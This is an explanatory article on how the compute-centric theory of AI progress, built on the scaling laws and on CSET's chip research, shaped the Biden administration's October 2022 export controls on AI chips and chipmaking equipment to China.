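# The Compute-Centric View of AI Progress in the Biden National Security Team

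## What does it mean to say that computing power drives AI progress?

Chris McGuire worked on technology and China at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates security policy, for almost three years under President Biden. In a 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, he recalled that the administration "had a theory" that "the scaling laws were going to hold". He meant that AI models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, and that the chips supplying this power would therefore become more important. On October 7, 2022, less than two months before the release of ChatGPT, the administration barred sales of the most AI-relevant chips to China and restricted the equipment for making them.

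The belief behind that decision is the compute-centric view of AI, which holds that growth in computing power is the main driver of what AI systems can do, and so the main thing for policy to act on. A small group of officials brought this view into the White House in 2021, and it shaped American chip policy until the administration ended in January 2025. McGuire was recalling it in 2026, when he knew how ChatGPT and its successors had turned out, so his account is weaker evidence about 2021 than a memo from that year would be. But it does state the theory plainly. The theory rests on a piece of technical research that most people outside the field have never come across.

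### Compute, training and inference

People in AI say "compute" for computing power, and they use the word loosely. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, it can mean the hardware, the speed of the hardware, or computing resources in general. For comparing models, the useful quantity is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into making one. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal places. (FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar, is a measure of speed.)

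A language model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training sets. During training, the model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the model can continue a text and do many other tasks. In inference, the trained model produces answers while its parameters stay fixed.

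The cost of training is easy to estimate. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model computes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much as that, so four more operations, which makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives this calculation for GPT-3, which OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT. GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations per second would need ten years to do that many. (The calculation leaves out a step in which the model relates tokens to one another, which typically adds less than 10%.) According to Inside Privacy's *International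 AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. That is over three hundred times as much as GPT-3 used.

Ordinary processors are impractical for work on this scale, so developers use AI chips, which do the same simple arithmetic many times in parallel. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images. Researchers began using GPUs to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012. A big training run now uses tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips for weeks or months.

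Producing a single answer takes very little compute compared with training. GPT-3 needs two operations per parameter to produce a token, about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, so a user would have to generate some 900 billion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training. Enough users together do generate that many. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long study of compute regulation, judged that inference already took up most of the world's AI compute. Chips therefore matter for both training and inference, and a country short of them might manage to train one good model but be unable to serve it to many people.

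### The scaling laws

That more compute produces better models is an empirical finding, not a consequence of this arithmetic, and the officials' theory relied on it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many language models at OpenAI on one collection of web pages. They varied model size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the amount of text from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They also varied the depth and width of the networks, and the number of tokens used for each adjustment of the parameters.

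Each time, they measured the model's loss, or how badly it predicted text held back from training. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%, since e^-3 is about 0.05.

On logarithmic axes the results fell on straight lines. With N for parameters, D for training tokens and C for compute, the fitted formulas were:

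L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Compute here is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The third formula assumes that the developer uses compute well, and each formula holds only where the other inputs are not the bottleneck. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude.

Because the exponents are small, loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or 0.89, a drop of about 11%. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.67, raising the typical probability of the right token from 5% to 7%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, about a million times. These returns diminish steeply, but the finding was valuable because they do so regularly. Before paying for a far more expensive model, a laboratory could train small ones cheaply, draw a line through their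 results, and estimate roughly what loss the larger model would reach. OpenAI did this for GPT-3. Kaplan and McCandlish predicted that a giant model would show continued gains, and used the scaling laws to help decide how large to make it and how much text to train it on.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of one with forty-eight. This result favors the view that scale matters more than cleverness, but it applies to only one design, the Transformer, which most leading language models still use. When the same team tested an older design, the LSTM, it could not match the Transformer on tokens late in a passage.

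Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, took up a question of budgeting. Given a fixed amount of compute, should a developer build a bigger model or train a smaller one on more text? Kaplan's formulas favoured size: with ten times the compute, make the model about 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times the text. Developers had largely gone that way, and most of the big models of the time, GPT-3 among them, had trained on around 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team, at the AI company DeepMind, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a single formula to the results:

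L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable text is even for an ideal predictor. The middle term is the penalty for too small a model, and the last term is the penalty for too little training text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. They traced the disagreement with Kaplan partly to the schedule by which the adjustments shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run regardless of length, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. Kaplan's models were also mostly much smaller.

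The team then tested this conclusion against Gopher, an existing DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Using the same amount of compute, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or twenty per parameter. According to the formula, Gopher's main shortage was training text, which added 0.25 to its loss, while its limited size added only about 0.05. For Chinchilla, the corresponding figures are about 0.16 and 0.08, giving a total loss of 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

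The coefficients are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, challenged the original's confidence intervals, one of which ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. The general lesson is better supported, since Hoffmann and colleagues reached similar proportions by three methods and then built a model whose performance supported them. This slightly complicates the compute-centric view. Loss did fall smoothly with scale, but two models trained with equal compute performed clearly differently because the developers of one knew better how to allocate it.

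Nobody could derive from theory whether the scaling laws would hold. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear. Kaplan's team expected the trend to flatten at some point, because text is never fully predictable. They also calculated that their formulas would start to contradict each other at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, which is only about three times the compute of GPT-3. The contradiction arose because their recipe added text so slowly. Hoffmann's recipe largely removes it, and the biggest runs of 2025 used something like a hundred times the compute at which Kaplan's team had placed the contradiction. But Hoffmann's paper did not exist in 2021, so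 anyone who said then that the scaling laws would hold was betting on an unexplained pattern that its own discoverers expected to flatten eventually.

### Why a lower loss is not an ability

Governments value a lower loss only for what it lets AI systems do. McGuire's examples of what was at stake were military logistics, battlefield decisions and cyber operations. Neither scaling paper has a formula for predicting capabilities of this kind from loss.

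Tests of GPT-3 show how loosely a model's loss can be connected to its performance on particular tasks. Brown and colleagues found fairly smooth improvement with scale on many tasks, "though not all". GPT-3 recovered a word with stray symbols between its letters about 67% of the time, but a word spelled backwards only 0.4% of the time. No one could have predicted from its loss which of these two rather similar puzzles it could do. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher overall but did worse in four of the 57 MMLU subjects; in college mathematics it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%.

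Models can also improve more than expected. In 2021, a group of 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score any model would reach. Their average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla passed the 2023 forecast in March 2022, though its loss, calculated with the formula, was less than 3% below Gopher's.

A percentage change in loss is a poor guide to how much has changed. Suppose a developer took ten times Chinchilla's compute and split it evenly between parameters and text. The formula then gives a loss of about 1.86 instead of 1.94, a fall of 4%. But no model can remove 1.69 of that loss, and the part that a better model could remove falls by nearly 30%. Kaplan and colleagues similarly argued that a small decrease close to the minimum might bring a large change in quality. They compared loss to economic growth, which is smooth in total but doesn't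 show which inventions lie behind it.

The scaling laws gave officials good reason to expect that more compute would produce better models overall, but much weaker reason to expect any particular ability at any particular time.

### Four claims in one theory

McGuire's theory contained more than a scaling law. In the same answer he said that AI was going to get good very fast, that chips and large data centres would be extremely important to it, and that the United States was in a position to control them. The compute-centric view joins four claims:

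- Prediction: the compute that goes into a model predicts how capable it will be.
- Scarcity: compute is the input in shortest supply, so whoever has more of it gets ahead.
- Control: a government can decide who gets it.
- Timing: the trend leads to very powerful AI soon.

They sound like steps of a single argument, and people tend to accept or reject them together. Each can be true without the next.

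Compute can predict capability even when it is not the scarcest input. AI also needs algorithms and data, which Ben Buchanan, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), grouped with compute as the AI triad, and it needs people who know how to combine them. Any of these could run short before compute does. For a training run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat above the level that the largest runs had probably reached in 2025, Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates imply a need for 21 trillion tokens of text, fifteen times what Chinchilla had. If a developer had plenty of chips but too little good text, compute would still predict capability, other things being equal, but the project would need more text rather than more compute.

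The case for controlling compute rests on particular features of the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four: compute is detectable, since large data centres are hard to hide; excludable, since a seller can refuse a buyer; quantifiable; and the product of a very concentrated supply chain. These are facts about an industry, and they could change even if the scaling laws did not. Scarcity alone would not make compute controllable, since first-rate researchers are also scarce and a government can do little to stop them from moving abroad or publishing.

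Claims about timing are the furthest from the evidence in the scaling papers. They usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. People with short timelines expect AGI, or something about as powerful, within a few years. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that many leaders of the top AI laboratories believe the scaling laws will continue to hold, and that if they do, superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive within three to five years. He adds that other researchers are more sceptical. Neither Kaplan's formulas nor Hoffmann's include time. Getting a date from them requires forecasting how fast developers will add compute, and then saying what loss, if any, corresponds to AGI, which nobody has measured. McGuire spoke of AI improving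 "on an exponential", but the exponential growth was in compute. Under Kaplan's exponent, each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by the same 11%, and whether that seems like slow or revolutionary progress depends on the abilities that come with it.

Conversely, someone might have short timelines because they expect a breakthrough in algorithms that needs little hardware. That person accepts the claim about timing but rejects the one about scarcity, and would see little use in controlling chips.

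McGuire's case for the export controls relied on some of these claims but not others. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that his colleagues varied in how convinced they were, and that he would perhaps have called the continuation of the scaling laws "a strong possibility, but not at all a guarantee". He also said that their thinking did not depend on AGI or on a sudden explosion of machine intelligence. He said they wanted as large a lead over China as they could get, whatever AI turned out to be, and expected the controls to pay off "no matter what". But the reason he gave applies only to a world where AI chips matter a lot, in which he said the controls are obviously good policy. His argument therefore doesn't need short timelines, but it does need prediction and scarcity, because those are the reasons chips would matter.

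## How did security analysts come to see computing power as decisive?

Several officials who held this theory had worked on it at CSET, which opened in early 2019, before they entered government. By the time Biden took office two years later, the centre's researchers had explained to policymakers in one sentence what AI is made of, argued that Washington was neglecting the hardware, and drawn up a plan to keep the machines that make advanced chips out of China.

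### A new centre and its funder

CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research organisation of the American intelligence agencies. In Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown* (2019), he described AI as a topic on which "the demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply". He wanted to catch up with that demand before CSET took on other technologies. According to *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), the centre's subject for its first two years was AI and advanced computing, so hardware was on the agenda from the start. Tarun Chhabra, who co-wrote the paper, later went to the White House with Buchanan.

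Open Philanthropy, a foundation that counts the risks of advanced AI among its main causes, gave $55 million over five years to start Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It explained the grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). The foundation expected governments to face more and more decisions about AI and wanted them to have good advice. It also thought that security officials cared too much about being ahead. It considered accidents and arms races some of the worst risks, and thought a "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make them much worse.

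Open Philanthropy worried that its grant might fund premature advice on a poorly understood technology, and that this advice could encourage premature regulation. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in 2021, but Open Philanthropy gave another $38.9 million that August, on top of $8 million in January, bringing its total to just over $100 million. By July 2022 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, according to the *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* page on EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

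The funder's stated worries when it made this grant were, if anything, at odds with the later chip controls. CSET's chip researchers went on to argue for preserving an American and allied lead, which is a kind of technological superiority. The grant does explain how the research reached officials, because CSET's declared goals included preparing people for important policy jobs and briefing those who already held them. CSET later listed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, among the agencies it had briefed.

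### Three inputs, with one ranked first

Buchanan, a member of the founding team, was known for his writing on cyber operations. In August 2020 CSET published his report *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, written for policymakers with no technical background. He summarized the triad in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists had long used this three-part division, and Buchanan proposed it as a way to think about policy.

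The report describes algorithms as the methods by which a system learns, whether from labelled examples, from patterns in unlabelled data, or by trial and error. Data supplies what there is to learn. Buchanan was wary of the popular comparison between data and oil, because barrels of oil are interchangeable, while a billion shopping records are no use for teaching a system to recognise tanks. The prejudices of the people who produced the data can also end up in the finished system. On computing power, he drew on the "bitter lesson" of the AI researcher Richard Sutton, that simpler methods with more compute repeatedly outperform clever attempts to build human knowledge into machines.

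*The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security*, a summary by a student on an AI safety course, shows how each input suggests a different policy. If algorithms matter most, a country should compete for the few people who can invent them, including those abroad. If data matters most, a government can make better use of what it already holds, such as medical records and satellite images, and deal with the bias in it. If compute matters most, attention shifts to the chip supply chain and to whether domestic university researchers can afford to use the hardware.

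Buchanan did not present compute as sufficient. His main example was GPT-3, which he credited to nearly a trillion words of text, a clever algorithm, and days of work by powerful computers. GPT-3 needed all three, so the triad alone is no reason to prioritize chips over immigration policy.

Buchanan gave a reason in a magazine article the same summer, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, which Foreign Affairs published and Majalla reprinted. According to its subtitle, computing power, not data, is the secret to dominance in technology. He wrote that policymakers talked constantly about data and algorithms but treated compute as "a boring commodity". The compute used to train top AI systems had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. If a phone battery that lasted a day in 2012 had improved as much, it would have lasted over 800 years by 2018. He added that GPT-3's training text and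 algorithm "would have been useless" without its computing power.

That last remark is equally true of the text and the algorithm, as his own report implies. The article's stronger argument is that China was far behind in chips, though it did well in data and had made real progress in algorithms. China had been trying to catch up in chips since 1977, but it still imported 84% of them, and foreign companies made half of those produced in China. American firms dominated the software for designing chips, while the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held more than 90% of the market for the equipment that makes them. Buchanan ranked compute first mainly because it was "a powerful point of leverage between nations". This is the claim about control, one of the four that make up the compute-centric view, and it would be sensible even if algorithms contributed just as much to AI progress.

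He recommended that the United States consider restricting exports of some processors or of manufacturing equipment. He thought equipment was the more promising target because China was less likely to learn to make it. He also warned that cutting off Western competition could help China's industry in the long run, and that there was probably little time to act. He wanted support for domestic chipmaking and affordable compute for academics as well.

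Buchanan has since given the scaling laws a larger role in explaining how he came to his view. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said that his conviction formed between 2018 and 2020, as the scaling laws became clear, and he called the OpenAI paper on them probably the strongest technical signal of 2020. That may well be how it happened, but he did not cite the paper in the Foreign Affairs article, where he relied on the 300,000-fold trend, GPT-3 and the structure of the chip industry. He also said in 2025 that he could not have proved his ideas to anyone in 2021, although the article reads more confidently than that.

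### What an old chip costs

The leverage exists only if a country cannot get by with worse chips. Saif Khan, a CSET researcher who later joined the Biden White House, did most of the research on this question. He and Alexander Mann explained the engineering in CSET's *AI Chips* (2020). AI chips can do so much arithmetic in parallel because the calculations are identical, predictable and independent of each other. They can also keep data closer to where the arithmetic happens and use less precise numbers, which take fewer transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating). Khan and Mann estimated that a chip a thousand times as efficient as an ordinary processor was equivalent to 26 years of normal improvement.

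The age of the chip matters as well. Newer chips have smaller transistors, which switch faster and waste less electricity. The industry labels each generation by a size in nanometres (nm), and the newest in 2020 was 5 nm. With older chips, the electricity bill alone soon becomes unaffordable.

Khan (2020), in *Why AI Chips Matter*, combined the gains from newer manufacturing technology and specialised design. Over a typical three-year life, a chip made with the latest technology was at least 10 times as cost-effective as a similar older one. Specialising the design for AI improved cost-effectiveness in training by a further factor of 10 to 1,000, for a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times. A training run costing $10 million on the best AI chips would thus cost between $1 billion and $100 billion on old general-purpose processors. Khan concluded that any country wanting to compete in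 AI needed state-of-the-art AI chips, which only 8.5% of the world's chip-factory capacity could make.

The widest of these gaps was never relevant to China, which could design its own specialised chips but had difficulty manufacturing them. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) calculates what would happen if the United States and its allies stopped China from making chips below a given size.

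| China cannot make chips at or below | Cost of using the chips it can still make, compared with 5 nm | Khan's view of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | Moderately effective at first, since China already had many such factories |
| 28 nm | 13 times | Highly effective, at least in the near term |
| 16 nm | 5 times | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | Less than twice | Effective for longest, but perhaps too narrow to matter much |

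These arguments are about cost, which a government can choose to pay. At five times the price, a $10 million training run becomes a $50 million one, which is small next to the $15 billion a year that, by Khan's estimate, China was spending on chip subsidies. A $1 billion run becomes a $5 billion one, and at that scale the extra cost starts to matter. So the cost argument depends on the leading models needing more and more compute. If their compute needs stopped growing, old chips would eventually be good enough.

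It is also hard to predict how a handicap of this size would affect the finished model. A developer with a fixed budget can buy only a fifth as much compute if chips are five times as expensive. By Kaplan's formula, that raises the model's loss by about 8%. Officials could use Khan's figures to estimate how much more China would have to spend, but not to determine which military or commercial abilities it would go without.

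### Machines before chips

CSET's first paper on the subject came out in December 2019, a month before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), Khan identified photolithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, as the chokepoint in China's supply chain. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that a government can cut off those who depend on it. Only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced photolithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and cost more than $100 million each. ASML and Japan's Nikon were the only suppliers of the next best kind, called argon fluoride immersion. Without these machines and certain American and Japanese tools for other steps, China would eventually be unable to make anything better than 90 nm chips,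 while the best AI chips used 16 nm or less.

Khan expected China to need at least a decade to build a competitive photolithography industry. He judged that China had the money and blueprints but lacked the practical know-how engineers pick up on the job, and he admitted that nobody knew how long a determined effort to acquire that know-how would take. He was also cautious about controls, because equipment makers would lose sales and might move abroad to escape the rules, as American satellite firms had done, and China could retaliate.

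Two months later, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020) explained why hardware was a better target than software or data, the other two parts of the triad. General-purpose AI software was mostly free online already. Carrick Flynn wrote that restricting it would be like making American researchers mail encyclopedias to one another while everyone else used Wikipedia. Most datasets were also poor targets, and existing law already covered the militarily sensitive ones. Chip-making equipment was a better target because the machines were few, enormous and hard to copy, and nearly all of them came from democracies.

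Flynn wanted the United States to restrict chipmaking equipment before it placed new controls on AI chips, which he called "not yet a promising target". He cited the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When American rules stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China used processors of its own design, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, while Chinese chipmakers gained money and experience. Flynn argued that blocking chips while still selling China the tools to make them would help fund its independence from American chips.

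Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, estimated what export controls on chipmaking equipment could achieve. Chinese companies had 15.2% of the world's chipmaking capacity, or 3% when newer chips were given more weight. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refused to sell China machines able to make chips of 45 nm or less, and its existing ones wore out, those shares would fall to 10.6% and 0.2%. The projection assumes that every supplier joins in, that China loses all its capacity at 45 nm or less, and that it finds no substitutes.

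The 2021 brief arranged these ideas into steps. The allies would first deny China chipmaking tools, along with certain materials and software, by refusing export licences as a rule instead of granting them case by case. If that proved politically impossible or failed, they could try to hold back Chinese chip design. Once China depended on imports, the suppliers could decide which Chinese buyers got advanced chips, and perhaps who could rent large amounts of computing power over the internet. Khan wanted the producing countries to act together because broad controls by the United States alone would send customers to foreign suppliers and damage the American industry. He still thought China might make an unexpected advance in photolithography, which was one reason to restrict other tools as well, so that China would have to replace them all at once.

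Making China dependent was meant to give the allies a say over how it used chips. Khan listed dangers including military AI, code-breaking, nuclear weapons design and mass surveillance, and he wanted to keep the chips from China's armed forces and other state bodies. But he also wrote that the allies "should broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses". Khan and Flynn had said much the same in 2020, reasoning that steady imports would weaken the demand for Chinese factories.

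In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan said that the theory was worked out long before the government acted on it, since many of the group had written about it in 2019 and 2020. The papers support this for manufacturing equipment. But the other half of the October 2022 policy, which kept the best AI chips from Chinese companies as well as from the Chinese state, went well beyond what CSET's chip researchers had recommended in print.

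### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 to recommend what the country should do about AI, soon gave Washington similar advice. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) lists Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as chairman and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as vice chairman. Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, and Matheny were also members. McGuire led the commission's research.

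In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny licences for exporting EUV and argon fluoride immersion machines to China. Khan had proposed the same partners, the same machines and the same licensing policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* credits the report with a lasting influence on policy and on who went into government to carry it out.

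CSET and the commission reached the same conclusion, but they were less separate than an official in 2021 might have thought. Matheny directed CSET while serving on the commission, and Flynn had thanked Matheny and Khan for comments on his paper about export controls. The commission gave the equipment plan standing with Congress and the agencies, but its agreement with CSET is only weak evidence that the plan was right.

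### Doubts inside CSET

Some researchers at CSET questioned whether compute would keep driving AI progress. In January 2022, nine months before the export controls, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser published *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* They asked what it would cost to sustain the trend Buchanan had cited in *Foreign Affairs*, a 300,000-fold increase in compute that works out to a doubling every 3.4 months.

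Extending the trend soon produced absurd costs. Khan's range for the leading systems at Google's DeepMind started at $5 million per training run. If that cost doubled every 3.4 months, it would pass $25 trillion, about the annual output of the American economy, in a little over six years. Cheaper computing would delay this only slightly. In Lohn and Musser's own projection of the trend, the largest model would cost more than America's GDP by about 2027. They added that there would not be enough chips, and that getting so many to work together on one model was a serious engineering problem. They concluded that progress over the next decade would have to come from better algorithms as well as bigger machines, and advised the government to invest more in people and efficient methods.

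The paper was right that growth in compute would slow. Had compute kept doubling every 3.4 months after GPT-3, the largest training runs would have grown about 200,000-fold in five years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs of 2025 used well over 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is a doubling roughly every six months. No training run has cost anything close to the annual output of a national economy. But a thousandfold increase is still large, and a reader who took the paper as a sign that scaling was nearly over would have been wrong.

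The paper's argument mainly weakened the compute-centric view's claim about timing. Anyone who had extended the old trend to estimate when very powerful AI would arrive was expecting far more compute than developers could buy. But if chips are too scarce and expensive for everyone who wants them, denying compute to a rival may do more damage.

A second challenge came from people who build AI systems. In 2023 Musser, Lohn and other CSET researchers published *"The Main Resource Is the Human"*, a survey that asked more than 400 AI researchers what mattered most to progress and what held back their own work. Overall, respondents put more weight on skilled people than on compute. Here CSET's own evidence favoured the algorithm side of the triad, along with the training and immigration policies that Buchanan had attached to it.

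The survey came too late to influence the October 2022 controls, and it measured something different from what the officials cared about. The case for controlling chips was about companies that train the largest models, and a survey of the whole field reaches relatively few of their employees. Most AI researchers never train such models. A researcher who tests ideas on a few chips can truthfully say that a good colleague would help more than extra hardware, while a company preparing a training run on tens of thousands of chips is still short of hardware.

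## How did the view win support inside the White House?

By the spring of 2021, several people who had argued for controlling chips had White House jobs where they could try it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which interviewed 33 former officials for a study of Biden's China strategy, lists several of their posts. Matheny left CSET to become deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, a job split between the NSC and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and Khan joined the NSC as a director in April. McGuire, a State Department civil servant who had been on loan to the NSCAI, went first to OSTP and then to the NSC, where he became deputy senior director. Buchanan held several White House posts, the last as special adviser on AI. He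 told ChinaTalk that Teddy Collins was also one of the "small group of us" who arrived with convictions about computing power.

Chhabra's directorate was new. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, an interview after he left office, that he had created it "from whole cloth" because he thought the overlap of technology and national security would be defining. NSC staff work in directorates, each covering a region or a subject. A senior director can call officials from the departments to meetings, which a think tank can't do, and can send papers up to the cabinet.

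Buchanan recalls that Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope" while COVID, Afghanistan and then Ukraine took up most people's attention. Few others in the White House cared much about AI, so the group probably met little resistance on that subject. The serious arguments were about China and trade.

### From equipment to chips

According to The Wire China, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, members of the group were told during the presidential transition to start work on export controls for chipmaking equipment. CSET and the NSCAI had recommended these controls. The group then extended the plan to AI chips. It also proposed using the foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, to stop companies in other countries from selling the chips to China.

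Early in 2020, Flynn thought it was too soon to restrict AI chips, and Khan wanted China's commercial buyers to keep getting them. Two events after Flynn wrote help explain the extension. The first was the release of GPT-3, which Buchanan says was enough, together with the scaling laws paper, to convince him and others who would soon join the administration. The second was the Trump administration's use of the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. Flynn had worried that China would replace American processors with its own designs, and a rule that kept those designs out of Taiwan's factories addressed much of that worry.

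Inside the government, the group's argument went further than the published scaling laws. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the directorate assumed an exponential relation between computing power and AI capabilities over time, so that small actions near "the start of the scaling curve" would have large effects later. Kaplan's formula gives no such relation, but growth in compute does compound. Suppose that controls cut the yearly growth of China's AI compute from fourfold to twofold. After five years, China would have a thirty-second of the compute it would otherwise have had. If the controls started two years later, it would have an eighth at the same date. That is a good reason to act early if compute is what matters. But by Kaplan's formula, the shortage would raise a model's loss by 19% in the first case and 11% in the second, and nobody knew which abilities, if any, a model would lack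 because of that difference.

The directorate consulted others, including the Pentagon, OSTP and, informally, the leading AI laboratories. The laboratories knew more than anyone about scaling, so asking them was a sensible way to learn about the trend. But people there also believed in it most, which made the laboratories a poor place to find someone who doubted it. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, remembers that the idea was not widely accepted elsewhere.

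Buchanan recalls Matheny asking the group how many other technologies offered a similar opportunity, and whether they could do the same for ten more. They later did something similar with biology equipment, but Buchanan knows of nothing else on the scale of chips. Matheny was asking about leverage as much as about AI. Chips attracted the group because they seemed to drive a very important technology and because a few friendly countries controlled their production. It is hard to tell from the officials' later accounts how much either reason alone would have persuaded them.

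In the summer of 2021 the Principals Committee, the NSC's cabinet-level meeting, approved an internal technology strategy paper that set out the directorate's approach. McGuire and Chhabra worked with the NSC's international economics staff to find the chokepoints in the supply chain and the legal powers for using them. An initial plan was ready by late 2021. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party that year why the government wouldn't do to Russia, which was then massing troops on Ukraine's border, what it was planning to do to China. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the United States immediately used the foreign direct product rule against it, eight months before using the rule for the China chip controls.

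### The argument over dependence

Biden had signed off on the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China, but the rule came out only in October. The departments agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far to go and whether the controls would work. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NSC, the Pentagon, and the State and Energy Departments were on one side, and the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative were on the other, with the Treasury the most outspoken.

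Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, preferred to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Treasury officials thought China would catch up whatever the United States did. If Chinese companies were still using American chips by then, that would give Washington leverage in talks about AI. Cutting them off would push them to build their own industry, and the United States would lose both influence and sales. These officials distrusted Beijing, which in their experience had often said one thing and done another, but they put more value on economic ties.

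On chips, this was closer to what Khan and Flynn had published in 2020 than the eventual policy was. They also wanted China to keep buying chips, but they relied on withholding chipmaking equipment so that China could not build competitive factories even if it wanted to.

The other side replied that China's dependence was already ending because President Xi Jinping was trying to replace American chips and software. They argued that continued sales would help China's armed forces and hackers develop AI sooner without delaying its independence. Alan Estevez, who headed the Commerce Department's BIS, made a similar argument to The Wire China in 2026. China had announced in 2015 that it meant to make its own advanced technology, and he thought it was practised at learning from foreign suppliers and then undercutting them.

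The Carnegie Endowment (2022) saw the rule as an attempt to settle a long debate over whether to damage Chinese capabilities now or keep American leverage for later. The scaling argument supported acting now, because if AI was going to improve quickly with compute, chips in the next few years mattered more than influence over chips in the 2030s. A Treasury official who doubted this had no particular reason to use the leverage early. But someone who thought Chinese self-sufficiency was coming anyway could reach the NSC's conclusion without any opinion on scaling laws.

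Biden ended up agreeing with the hard-liners. According to former officials, he thought it was common sense not to supply China with technology that could endanger American lives.

### From Taiwan to October 7

The two main accounts explain the long delay differently. The Carnegie Endowment attributes it to disagreement among the departments and to industry lobbying, which one NSC official called a "scorched-earth campaign". The Wire China puts more weight on months of negotiations with the reluctant governments of Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies made much of the equipment the controls were meant to cover. The accounts are compatible if Biden's approval early in the year settled that there would be controls but not exactly what they would cover.

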